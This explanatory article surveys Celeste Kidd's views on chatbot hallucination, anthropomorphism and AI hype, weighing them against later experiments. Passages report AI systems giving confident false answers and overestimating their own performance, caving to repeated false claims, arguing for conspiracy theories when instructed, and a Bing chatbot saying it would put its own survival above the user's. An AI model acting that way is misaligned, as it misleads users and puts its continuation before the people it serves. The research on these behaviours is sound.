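# Celeste Kidd's public commentary on generative AI, hallucination and AI hype

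## Who Celeste Kidd is and where she has spoken about AI

Celeste Kidd is a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how people come to know things and feel sure of them. Since early 2023 she has also publicly criticized generative AI, systems trained on large collections of human-made material to produce text, images or sound on request. She worries most about chatbots, which can give false answers in a confident tone. Kidd thinks a person who takes in such an answer while still making up their mind may find the error very hard to correct later.

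Kidd graduated from the University of Southern California in 2007, having studied print journalism and linguistics. She earned a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences at the University of Rochester in 2013 under Richard Aslin, a specialist in infant learning. She joined the Rochester faculty in 2012 and became director of its Baby Lab in 2014. In 2017 she and several others sued the university over its handling of sexual harassment complaints, and *Time* magazine named her among the "Silence Breakers", its Persons of the Year. The plaintiffs settled for $9.4 million in 2020. Kidd has run her own lab at Berkeley since 2018.

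### Curiosity, certainty and false belief

The lab runs behavioural experiments, many of them with babies, and pairs them with computational models. According to the Jacobs Foundation's profile *Celeste Kidd*, the researchers use eye-tracking and touchscreen tasks to learn which pieces of the available information a child picks out. They then use a model to make their explanation precise enough to be proven wrong. For example, when a baby watches a series of events on a screen, one simple model counts how often each event has occurred, and a slightly richer one tracks which event tends to follow which. Each model predicts when the baby should find the next event surprising, and the researchers can compare those predictions with how long babies keep looking.

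In Imbue's November 2022 podcast interview *Celeste Kidd, UC Berkeley*, Kidd pointed out that neither model can represent the conclusion that a sequence is random. A baby might reach that conclusion, and it would then be sensible to look away because there would be nothing left to learn. She thought it likely that babies can do this and called it an open question whether adults can. She was also wary of the popular belief that children are more curious than adults. People often ask her about it, and some grant applications assume it, but she doubts that anyone knows it to be true.

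Of Kidd's research, her work on certainty is the most relevant to what she later said about AI. Certainty here means how sure a person feels of a belief, which can differ a good deal from how likely the belief is to be true. Kidd told Imbue that, in the kind of conceptual reasoning she tested, people use a shortcut rather than basing their certainty on the evidence and how many other explanations remain possible. The best predictor of whether they say they are certain is whether they got the last few answers right. Someone working out a hidden rule by trial and error may guess correctly three or four times, decide that they have it, and still feel sure after they start getting answers wrong, which Kidd called weird. This is a failure of calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated person is right about 80% of the time on answers given with 80% confidence.

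Kidd says that people disengage once they reach some threshold of certainty, and that it then becomes hard to motivate them to revise the belief. This worries her, though she regards it as a drawback of a system that mostly works. In her account for the Jacobs Foundation, boredom stops a learner from fixing on one thing forever. It sets in when a rough test suggests that the learner understands that thing well enough, but the learner sometimes passes the test too early and stops checking. Kidd also says that there is no distinction between acquiring knowledge and forming beliefs. In her view, everything anyone knows is a best guess from a small sample of the world, so the same process produces true and false beliefs.

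Two older lines of Kidd's research, neither involving machines, looked at how children adjust to the person giving them information. Kidd Lab's *Press* page lists several stories from April 2011 about the first, which found that a parent's "um" and "uh" can help toddlers learn new words. Kidd later counted such hesitations among what she called uncertainty signals, cues that a speaker may be wrong, and complained that chatbot answers lack them. The second was a new version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for a better reward. Kidd found that a child's willingness to wait depends partly on whether the adult making the promise has been reliable.

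In a more recent project, Kidd studies how people's concepts differ. She was the guest on "The science behind why we so often talk past each other", an episode of *You Are Not So Smart*, a general-audience podcast about reasoning. The episode starts from the argument over whether a hot dog is a sandwich. Her research suggests that two people are surprisingly unlikely to share the same concept of a sandwich, so many disagreements about facts are really about what a word covers. The episode came out on 17 April 2023, during her busiest months of commentary on chatbots, but its published description is about human disagreement and doesn't mention AI.

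Public and private funders support this work, including the US National Science Foundation, the defence research agency DARPA and the Templeton Foundation. The Jacobs Foundation also lists Google as a funder. Google's support is relevant because Kidd criticises the companies that make chatbots, though if anything it weakens the suspicion that she is biased against them.

### Hallucination, anthropomorphism and hype

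A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system produces as if it were fact, such as an invented court case with a plausible citation. The word is standard, but some people dislike it. Juliet Floyd, a philosopher at Boston University, objected to it on a radio programme to which Kidd also contributed, Philosophy Talk's *Alan Turing and the Limits of Computation* (2025). Floyd argued that something must already have the distinction between truth and falsity to hallucinate, and that ChatGPT does not have it, though the people reading its output do. Kidd's own writing from 2023 uses "fabrication". That word is also imperfect, because a person who fabricates a story normally knows that it is false, and Kidd held that the models of the time could not tell fact from fiction at all. Her argument does not depend on which word is used, because it concerns how a false sentence affects the person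 who reads it.

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities, such as understanding or intention, to something that is not human. Much of it is harmless. Floyd gave the example of people "feeding" a parking meter without thinking that it eats, and she also didn't mind people saying that a phone finds restaurants. Kidd is concerned about cases where such language changes behaviour. Someone who sees a chatbot as a knowledgeable conversation partner may accept its answers faster than the same words from a search page.

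AI hype means claims about what AI can do that go beyond the evidence. These include outright falsehoods and true results on narrow tests that a company presents as general understanding. Because the systems improve, a claim that was hype in 2023 may be an ordinary description in 2026, so any accusation of hype needs a date.

### What she has said about AI, and to whom

Kidd first reached a large machine learning audience in December 2019, when she gave a keynote at NeurIPS, the field's main annual conference. The talk, "How to Know", was about how people form beliefs. Later that month she appeared on the machine learning podcast TWIML, in an episode with the same title.

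Kidd's fullest statement of her views on generative AI is a two-page perspective in the 23 June 2023 issue of *Science*, written with Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist then at the Mozilla Foundation and Trinity College Dublin. They wrote for policymakers as well as the journal's readers, who are researchers in every discipline, and offered their psychology as a guide to regulation. They reported no new experiment, but used existing psychological findings about human learning to argue what chatbots would probably do to their users. Two reviewers assessed the article. Peer review of such a piece checks whether the reasoning holds together and the citations are fair, but it can't establish that the predicted harm occurs, because nobody had measured it.

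Most of the positions people associate with Kidd come from this article, which she wrote with Birhane: that confident false answers can become lasting beliefs, that developers oversell their systems and encourage people to see them as humanlike, that children are especially vulnerable, and that systems should be audited by people their developers do not control. Three of the fifteen references are to Kidd's papers, which support the passages on curiosity and certainty. Another three are to Birhane's, which support those on social bias and the tendency to see minds in machines. This split probably reflects what each of them contributed.

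A shorter version of this argument had appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* four months earlier. *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies' Guinea Pigs*, published on 25 February 2023, quoted Kidd on the lasting harm that misinformation can do to someone new to a subject. It also reported her comparison of OpenAI's public release of chatbots to putting a possible carcinogen in the drinking water. The point about misinformation reappears in *Science* with references, but the comparison does not. Since it was a remark to a journalist who chose which of her words to print, it should carry less weight as a statement of her considered view.

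Kidd Lab lists a second *Wall Street Journal* piece, from 1 April 2023, headlined "Artificial Intelligence is teaching us new, surprising things about the human mind". The lab files it under belief formation and the February article under ethics in AI. The headline is about what AI may reveal about people, and neither criticizes nor endorses chatbots.

Kidd's own words on AI become scarcer after the summer of 2023. The clearest are in the report that opened an episode of Philosophy Talk, a radio programme that brings philosophy to a general audience. The episode was first broadcast from San Francisco on 9 February 2025 and is due to air again on 13 December 2026. It was about Alan Turing, the mathematician who in 1950 proposed what people now call the Turing test. In Turing's original game, a questioner questions a man and a woman behind a screen and tries to work out which is the woman.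 A computer then takes the man's place. On the usual reading, a machine that the questioner cannot tell from a human has shown that it can think.

Kidd told the reporter, Sarah Lai Stirland, that this is more a psychological test than a test of computer intelligence, because the result depends on what people expect AI to be like. For example, a judge who expects computers to be stiff and literal will mistake a chatty one for a person, while a judge who has used chatbots daily for a year will look for different signs and may recognize that the same computer is a machine.

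The programme's two hosts debated whether a machine that fools people can think. Ray Briggs said that being fooled proves only that one has been fooled, as when someone passes off a coffee cup as gold. Josh Landy replied that nobody has better evidence for other people's minds than that they answer sensibly when spoken to. Kidd's remark doesn't settle whether machines can think, and she didn't offer it as an answer. It does undermine the practice of citing a fooled judge as a measurement of the machine. Her position on this is close to that of Floyd, who called the game "really a social test".

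Stirland also used two shorter clips of Kidd, after a recording of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak asking whether a computer could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. Kidd said that AI systems were not "going through things that haven't happened, but could". She said people could build specialised AI to do this, and some were trying, but the results "don't work that well". The clips are poor evidence of what she thinks of late-2026 systems, because they are a few edited seconds of radio from early 2025 at the latest, and AI has changed a lot since.

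The published material on Kidd's talks and podcast appearances is mostly publicity. World Summit AI Qatar listed her as a speaker for its meeting in Doha on 10 and 11 December 2024. The organisers' advance release, Zawya's *World renowned speakers to headline World Summit AI Qatar* (2024), has one line on her talk, which would examine psychology and generative AI and draw attention to the limitations of current AI architectures. The organisers hoped to attract health professionals, government officials and business leaders, who make purchasing and regulatory decisions. Kidd was due to discuss AI's limitations at an event that invited these people to join an "AI revolution". Because the release was published before the talk, it doesn't show which limitations she chose or how strongly she pressed the point.

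Kidd's most recent venue, Cathy O'Neil and Jake Appel's podcast *AI Skeptics*, is friendlier. O'Neil wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a 2016 book on the social damage that algorithms can do. According to the notes to Super Data Science's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On*, she also runs an algorithmic auditing company, so she has a professional interest in the kind of outside testing that Kidd recommends. The podcast belongs to OCEAN, a non-profit that O'Neil founded. In its listing, the hosts address the podcast to everyone, with a special greeting to young people, whom they think AI has served very badly.

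Kidd was the guest on the opening episode, "Hello world". MyPodcastData's *AI Skeptics* listing dates it to 22 December 2025 and gives its length as just under 33 minutes. O'Neil announced it on her blog on 3 January 2026, in mathbabe's *New podcast!! AI Skeptics* (2026). Kidd returned on 16 March 2026 for an episode O'Neil titled "The Kidd Lab Episode". The notice for it, mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026), announces a conversation on "how we change our minds", a subject Kidd was studying well before she commented on chatbots.

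## False answers given with confidence

Kidd and Birhane's argument in *Science* starts from the observation that people usually ask a chatbot something because they don't know the answer. Later experiments support their claim that people readily accept a chatbot's false answers, but give less support to their claim that the resulting beliefs are hard to correct.

### From a question to a fixed belief

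Suppose a newcomer asks a chatbot who built the town's old stone bridge. She has no opinion yet, and Kidd and Birhane hold that people are easier to influence the more uncertain they are. The chatbot names a Victorian engineer who never worked there. It answers smoothly, without pausing or saying "I think", and people form stronger beliefs when a source seems confident and knowledgeable.

Her uncertainty now drops, and so does her curiosity, just as they would have after a correct answer. A month later she reads an article by a local historian who credits somebody else, but on Kidd and Birhane's account she no longer weighs the evidence as she would have at the start. Meanwhile she sees the engineer's name again in a search summary and on a tourism website whose owner used the same chatbot, and each repetition makes it feel truer. Other residents ask the same question, get the same wrong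 name and repeat it to one another. Some publish it, and developers may collect those pages to train the next model.

A neighbour's mistake could start much the same chain of events, but Kidd and Birhane thought chatbots were worse because their answers never show hesitation, people readily treat them as knowledgeable agents, and one system answers so many people.

None of the studies the article cites measured a chatbot's effect on belief. The closest work concerns the risk scores that some courts use in sentencing, which may sway judges towards the software's predictions. The argument therefore depends on findings about puzzles, trivia and human teachers carrying over to chatbots. Kidd and Birhane asked for studies of this while the technology was still young.

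### The certainty and repetition studies

The article claims that people stop weighing new evidence, and cites the experiment behind Kidd's finding that certainty depends on whether people's last few answers were right. In *Certainty Is Primarily Determined by Past Performance During Concept Learning*, Martí, Mollica and colleagues (2018) asked 552 adults to work out the meaning of an invented word, "daxxy". Participants saw 24 shapes one at a time, guessed whether each was daxxy, learned whether they were right, and then reported how certain they were of the word's meaning. The hidden rule could be as simple as "red" or could combine colour, size and shape in complicated ways.

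The researchers also calculated how uncertain an ideal learner would be after the same evidence, given all the rules that still fitted it. They had expected this to predict people's certainty, but it was a poor predictor. The best predictor was accuracy over the previous five shapes, which accounted for 58% of the variance. That figure is based on averages for each trial and rule, so it leaves out differences between individuals. Martí told ZME Science that people could get the first 19 guesses wrong and the last five right, and feel very confident.

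The result gives only limited support to the claim Kidd and Birhane cite it for, because the experiment didn't test how people treat new information once they feel sure. Martí and colleagues doubted that the feeling of certainty is an important cause of behaviour in such tasks, since it was barely related to whether the current answer was right. Baer and Kidd's later review, *Learning with certainty in childhood*, gives the claim stronger support. It reports that adults' stated certainty predicts whether they look for more information and whether they change their minds.

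The daxxy result also suggests a danger that the article doesn't discuss. If people judge how much they know by a recent run of successes, they may judge a chatbot the same way, and five correct answers to easy questions could lead them to trust a wrong sixth answer. This is an extrapolation, since the daxxy participants rated their confidence in their own guesses. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, from May 2026, raises a similar worry that people might stop checking once AI is right often enough. More accurate chatbots would then make fewer errors, but users would catch a smaller share of them.

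On repetition, the article relies on *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings* (2022), by Fazio, Pillai and Patel. They analysed ratings from 435 American adults who had signed up to receive five text messages a day for 15 days. Each message contained a trivia statement, such as the false claim that Lima is the capital of Chile, and asked how interesting it was. On the sixteenth day, participants rated how true the statements were, from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). By then they had seen each of the ten key statements 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times.

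Belief rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of viewings doubled, so the second viewing added about as much as the ninth through sixteenth combined. Repetition raised belief in false statements as much as in true ones. The false statements averaged 3.87, just below "possibly true".

Kidd and Birhane say that repetition works even when a statement contradicts what a person already knows. Fazio and colleagues cite earlier experiments for this claim, because their own study used trivia that people mostly didn't know. They also note that the effect shrinks when people judge a statement's accuracy as they first read it. Their own participants, who took part on their phones, rated only how interesting the trivia was. Someone who asks a chatbot a factual question is presumably already thinking about truth, so repetition may affect her less than it affected those participants.

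### Why human error rates may be the wrong baseline

Kidd and Birhane reject the common defence of chatbots that people make mistakes too, because people often signal when they are unsure, with an "I think", a delay or a correction. Suppose a neighbour and a chatbot each answer a hundred questions and get ten wrong. The neighbour says "I think" before eight of the wrong answers and twelve of the right ones. A listener who checks only those twenty answers catches eight of the ten errors. If the chatbot gives all hundred answers in the same tone, the listener can't tell which ones to check.

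The argument depends on people having some sense of when they are wrong. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study by Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues that compared people's confidence in their answers with that of four chatbots. The tasks were answering trivia questions, predicting American football games and Academy Awards, and identifying hand-drawn sketches. Both groups were overconfident beforehand, but only the people adjusted their estimates afterwards. In Cash's illustration, people who expected 18 correct answers and got 15 would then estimate about 16. Gemini, Google's chatbot, predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.4. The data came from successive models over two years, all now old, but the results fit Kidd and Birhane's view of the models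 they were writing about.

Kidd's own research suggests that human hedges are less informative than the article makes them out to be. If people's certainty follows their last few results, a confident tone is a poor guide to whether a human speaker is right. Hedges are still useful as long as people hedge more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

The article also compares chatbots with human conversation, but people often use a chatbot in place of a web page. An encyclopedia entry is also written without hesitation, though it may have other signs of how far to trust it, which a chatbot can strip out. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, gives an example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. A reader of the original might have noticed the joke. *New sources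 of inaccuracy?* argues that such errors differ in kind from human mistakes, because the system neither understands accuracy nor intends to deceive.

Kidd and Birhane are right that equal error rates don't mean equal harm, but error rates still matter. A chatbot that gives one wrong answer in a hundred will cause fewer false beliefs than one that gives ten, even if both sound equally sure. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, reports research in which people tended to adopt AI answers uncritically, which made them more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. Whether they gain overall depends on how often the AI is right.

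### What chatbots can now signal

In 2023 Kidd and Birhane wrote that generative models had "no uncertainty representations" and that their architecture could not distinguish fact from fiction. Both statements now look too strong.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of a model's answers to its internal confidence, from "I am not sure" through "somewhat sure" to "sure". According to UC Irvine (2025), this helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, so the internal confidence must have carried some information about accuracy. The model's default answers didn't include such wording, which left out this useful information.

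In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told the model GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories. When they allowed it to lie, 22.8% of its checkable supporting claims were false. The share fell to 5.9% when they told it to use only accurate arguments, so the model must have some ability to distinguish true claims from false ones.

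Kidd and Birhane's description of how chatbots behave by default has held up better. In the 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that developers' tests reward guessing, because most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model with a 10% chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly would average 0.1 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average −0.8 points, and "I don't know" would score better. On this account, chatbots give false answers with confidence partly because of how people score them, which developers could change.

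Recent reports suggest progress, though they don't measure how well a chatbot's tone matches its accuracy. Axios says that AI tools might be hallucinating less, but that the remaining false answers come in polished, very confident language. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which researchers repeatedly pressed seven models with the same false statement. The models affirmed it in between 0.08% and 12.3% of their responses, a range wide enough to make it risky to generalise about "chatbots", as the 2023 article could more reasonably do. Some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the statement, and a user who gets a firm yes and then a firm no can't learn much from how confident the model sounds.

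### What users do with a confident answer

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) test the bridge example's opening most directly, in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants difficult questions that they could always decline to answer, and made the AI's advice deliberately wrong. Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" responses, whether people requested the advice or it appeared on the screen unasked. Participants with access answered correctly about a third as often as those without it, but were nearly twice as confident.

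When people were paid for accuracy and penalised for errors, they followed the AI less and suspended judgment more often, but they still suspended judgment far less often than people who had no AI. This is close to Kidd and Birhane's prediction that uncertainty falls after a wrong answer. Using advice that is always wrong helps isolate the effect, but it shows little about the overall result of using a chatbot that is usually right.

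The wording of an answer also affects how much people trust it. In Steyvers's experiments, the 301 participants consistently overestimated the accuracy of the default answers. UC Irvine reports that longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied the detail and confidence of AI replies separately. Their 304 participants each judged 24 statements, half of them factual claims and half opinions, on a scale from 0 to 100, then read an AI reply and judged again. Low-confidence replies used hedges such as "I'm not sure", and high-confidence replies used phrases such as "undoubtedly". Medium-confidence replies, the model's default, used neither. The researchers measured how many points each person moved towards the AI's position, so someone who went from 40 to 70 after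 the AI supported a claim scored 30.

| Tone of the reply | Average movement towards the AI |
|---|---|
| Low confidence | 10.6 points |
| Medium confidence | 15.6 points |
| High confidence | 13.2 points |

People were also more likely to switch sides altogether after medium-confidence replies than after low-confidence ones, but high confidence had no such effect. These confidence results support Kidd and Birhane's view that uncertainty signals matter, but they suggest that the dangerous answer is the plain, unhedged kind that chatbots give by default. That tone was the most persuasive, and emphatic assurance added nothing. More detailed replies were also more persuasive, and people with weaker initial opinions moved further, as the argument about uncertain users predicts.

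The AI answered every factual claim in this experiment correctly, so Wu and colleagues didn't test whether people accept false answers in the same way. Because the answers were correct, a hedge could push people away from the truth. A chatbot that hedged every answer would be no better calibrated than one that hedged none, and its users would learn to ignore the hedges.

### Can people change their minds back?

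In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. Conspiracy theories should be among the hardest beliefs to change if beliefs are stubborn once formed.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then tried to find out why in two experiments with 2,193 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their confidence in it and discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it. Average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 out of 100 in the first experiment and from 80.5 to 65.9 in the second. Among people who talked to the chatbot about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, it changed by only 1.4 points. Even the most convinced participants shifted, as did those whose friends and family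 shared the belief.

This supports Kidd's claim that chatbots can strongly influence belief, but it challenges her claim that confident beliefs resist correction, since these people were confident and many had presumably held their beliefs for a long time. However, the average participant still leaned towards the conspiracy theory afterwards, and fewer than a quarter of those who started on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side. The researchers also recruited people and gave them a tailored rebuttal, whereas Kidd's worry is partly about people who have lost interest and will never look for one.

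In the experiments, belief fell by only 3.8 points when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning. Warning participants that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and people with little trust in AI still changed their beliefs substantially. So most of the persuasion came from the evidence in the answers, and deference to a knowledgeable-seeming machine mattered less than Kidd and Birhane's account suggests.

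Invented evidence also persuades people. In the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, 3,996 Americans each chose a theory they were unsure about, so they were in the open state that Kidd describes. A chatbot then argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against, and the standard version was about as effective in both directions. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also raised belief substantially. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points among people it was supposed to persuade.

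The researchers then had a chatbot correct the false claims. Among participants who had talked to the version without safeguards, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. That rose to 99% after the misleading conversation with standard GPT-4o and fell to 10% after the correction. As in Kidd's argument, a chatbot had given false answers to uncertain people, but correction still worked.

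But Costello and colleagues corrected people within minutes and told them that the AI had misled them. The newcomer in the bridge example has a month to get used to the wrong name, and the correction she then sees doesn't mention the chatbot. None of these experiments tested that sequence.

Timing and format may both affect how well a false belief can be corrected. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports experiments run in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Chatbot conversations reduced new conspiracy beliefs in groups of 472 and 1,042 adults, compared with control groups that discussed something irrelevant or read a fact sheet. Evidence that the conversations also affected other conspiracy beliefs one to two months later was mixed. If a conversation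 works better than a fact sheet, published corrections may be as weak as Kidd fears, even where the belief can change.

There is less evidence on the article's largest claim, that a false belief shared by many users can pass through a population "in perpetuity". *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) makes the related argument that, because millions of people use the same few chatbots, a change to one of them could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction, but it reports no experiment. The conspiracy research by Costello and colleagues is a partial test, because they asked some participants to write a social media post and say whether they would share it. After a chatbot argued against a theory, the proportion who said they would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for one, the proportion rose by less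 than 9 points, too little to rule out chance. People seem to be more careful about what they repeat than about what they privately believe. That caution may not apply to the bridge example, because people risk embarrassment by posting a conspiracy theory but risk almost none by naming the wrong engineer.

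## Exaggerated claims, humanlike chatbots and the case for independent research

Kidd and Birhane hold AI companies responsible for how they present their chatbots as well as for the errors the chatbots make. They argue that presentation affects how much harm each error does, because people need less evidence to believe a source they already consider knowledgeable. Recent experiments give this argument mixed support, and AI's results in mathematics have made one of the article's main examples of hype out of date.

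### From marketing to belief

In their 2023 *Science* article, Kidd and Birhane reason that people need less information to become certain, and so stop looking, when a source seems confident and knowledgeable, and less still when it talks like a person. Suppose someone would normally want three web pages to agree before believing that a houseplant is safe for cats. If an advertisement has convinced them that chatbots are experts, one answer from a chatbot may be enough. The advertisement would then have affected what they believe about the houseplant without mentioning plants.

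People do some of this without help from advertisers. The article cites a 1944 experiment in which viewers of a simple animation saw intentions in the movements of geometric shapes. It adds that users now ask models to "see", "draw" and "speak", requests people normally make of one another.

The article explains why companies would encourage this in only one, unsourced sentence, which says that financial and liability interests lead them to present models as intelligent, sentient, empathetic or even childlike. Trinity College Dublin (2023) attributed the same words to Birhane in its announcement, so the point may originally have been hers, though Kidd endorsed it as co-author.

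The financial interest is easy to see, since 76.2% of participants in the first study of *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) said they would prefer an AI system more humanlike than the one they had just talked to. The liability interest is less obvious, but the idea may be that people who see a chatbot as an independent agent, or as a child that is still learning, will blame it rather than its maker for a bad answer.

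In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied how ChatGPT acquired its reputation, using company websites, interviews and blog posts by prominent Silicon Valley figures, and *New York Times* articles. Bareis concludes that these figures and a media frenzy together drove the hype. Correcting what companies say about their products would therefore address only part of it.

### Does seeming human raise trust?

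The experiment closest to Kidd's claim about marketing varied only what people heard about AI. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) assigned 470 American adults without AI expertise to watch one of three videos, or none. The videos were each less than five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. One explained how language models generate text, another described them as tools for particular tasks, and the third presented them as potential companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated how far they thought the models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired.

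People who had watched the companion video credited the models with more of these capacities than the other groups did. The result was the same nine months later with 604 new participants, who also used a model's responses to look up facts. Some of those responses were logically inconsistent, and people who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on them. Because a few minutes of plain explanation made people more careful, this is better evidence for the public education that Kidd and Birhane recommend than for the idea that humanlike marketing makes people too trusting.

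Changing the chatbot's design has produced weaker results. In its second study, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* found that a more humanlike design made people anthropomorphize the chatbot more but did not significantly raise behavioural trust across the whole sample. The effects differed between groups of users, and humanlike design may raise trust in some of them, as Kidd would expect.

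*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reports a similar puzzle. The researchers varied three features of an AI adviser, making eight versions. The features changed how humanlike the adviser seemed but had no direct effect on trust. Yet participants who saw the adviser as more humanlike trusted it much more. The researchers infer that design affects trust indirectly, by changing how human the adviser seems. But people who like an adviser for some other reason may rate it as both more human and more trustworthy. If so, a company would gain little trust by giving its chatbot a name and a friendly manner.

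Seeming competent may matter more to trust than seeming human. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 2,000 interactions. Warmth and cognitive empathy (an apparent grasp of what the user thinks and feels) predicted both trust and how humanlike the model seemed. Competence predicted trust but not humanlikeness, so people can trust a chatbot that seems capable without thinking of it as a person.

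The rest of the evidence is just as divided. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites an older experiment in which humanlike features raised trust in a self-driving vehicle, and another in which anthropomorphism was among the strongest predictors of whether people trusted and obeyed a robot. But *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) cites two studies in which anthropomorphic or trust-related wording had no overall effect on how people judged AI products. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), people trusted automation more after using a chatbot with a personality than before. The researchers attribute this partly to the humanlike design and partly to people's good experience with the system. A useful chatbot with no personality might have had the same effect.

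PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a study of 955 people who held a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o argued against the belief over two rounds of conversation, and belief fell whether or not people recognised that they were talking to an AI. Kidd and Birhane were probably right that a reputation for knowledge makes answers more persuasive, but they seem to have overestimated how much it matters that a chatbot seems human.

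### The charge of hype after 2026

The 2023 article says that hype contributes to "the popular misconception that these models exceed human-level reasoning". This was a misconception about the models of 2023, but current models do exceed human-level reasoning in mathematics.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its top tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it is now too easy to distinguish the best models from each other.

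Those problems had known answers, but in November 2026 AI systems settled a question that mathematicians had been unable to answer since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers much like the more familiar determinant, but without the minus signs. The determinant can be calculated quickly, and the question was whether the permanent can be too. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that it cannot, because the number of additions and multiplications needed grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Mathematicians call this result VP ≠ VNP. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

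Kidd's point about unearned trust can apply even to systems this capable. Trust is earned when it is based on a good record on the kind of question someone is asking. A tenant who reads about the proofs and then accepts a chatbot's reading of her lease has some evidence that AI is capable, but it comes from a different task and perhaps a different model from the one on her phone. She also has no way to check the advice line by line, as Lean can check a proof.

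Melanie Mitchell, who studies how to assess machine intelligence, raises a related caution in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* with the example of a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. The horse was responding to its questioners' unconscious movements. Such cues can't explain a machine-checked proof, but they are a more reasonable worry in ordinary conversation, where a user's wording often reveals the answer they hope for.

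Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* that capability is a poor predictor of how a model affects people, since models with similar capability scores can behave quite differently toward users.

Still, greater capability weakens Kidd's argument in one respect. People who trust a chatbot because of its advertising have reasons as bad as before, but they will form fewer false beliefs if the chatbot is nearly always right. The argument now applies best to subjects where chatbots make mistakes and users can't tell that the systems are less reliable.

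### The carcinogen comparison

In February 2023, Microsoft had just given more than a million people in 169 countries access to a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. In *For Chat-Based AI, We Are All Once Again Tech Companies' Guinea Pigs*, Kidd objected to OpenAI's approach of releasing a product first and looking for harm later. She compared it to putting a possible carcinogen in the drinking water to find out whether it causes cancer. Afterwards, she said, "you can't take it back—people have cancer now".

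The developers replied that there was no other way to find the problems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that showing people the tools early, "while still somewhat broken", was critical to getting enough input to fix them. Sarah Bird of Microsoft said the company was almost uniquely placed to gather feedback from users worldwide, and Tulsee Doshi of Google gave a similar reason for the planned release of its chatbot, Bard.

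Events at the time partly supported them. Users found that long conversations with Bing could turn strange, and one posted a reply in which the chatbot said it would probably choose its own survival over the user's. Microsoft then limited conversations to six questions. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, expected "a lot of harms" but thought it better for people to know they were coming. The developers also had a commercial reason to release early, because conversations with users gave them training data that slower competitors lacked.

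Kidd and Birhane answered this defence in *Science* a few months later. They argued that finding an error allows a developer to correct the model but doesn't help people who already believe the error. Their reply is fair, though the comparison with cancer exaggerates it. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a correction within minutes brought belief below its starting level, and cancer can't be reversed so easily. Chatbots also give their users many correct answers, whereas a carcinogen has no benefit for the people who drink it.

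A new drug is a better comparison, since it may help most patients and harm a few, and its maker must test it on volunteers before selling it. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, came close to saying this in the same newspaper article when he pointed out that drugs, vehicles and broadcasting all had standards for release and AI had none. Kidd's version does capture the lack of consent, which the drug comparison misses. Patients agree to take part in a trial, but Microsoft put its chatbot into a search engine that people already used, and was adding it to Skype.

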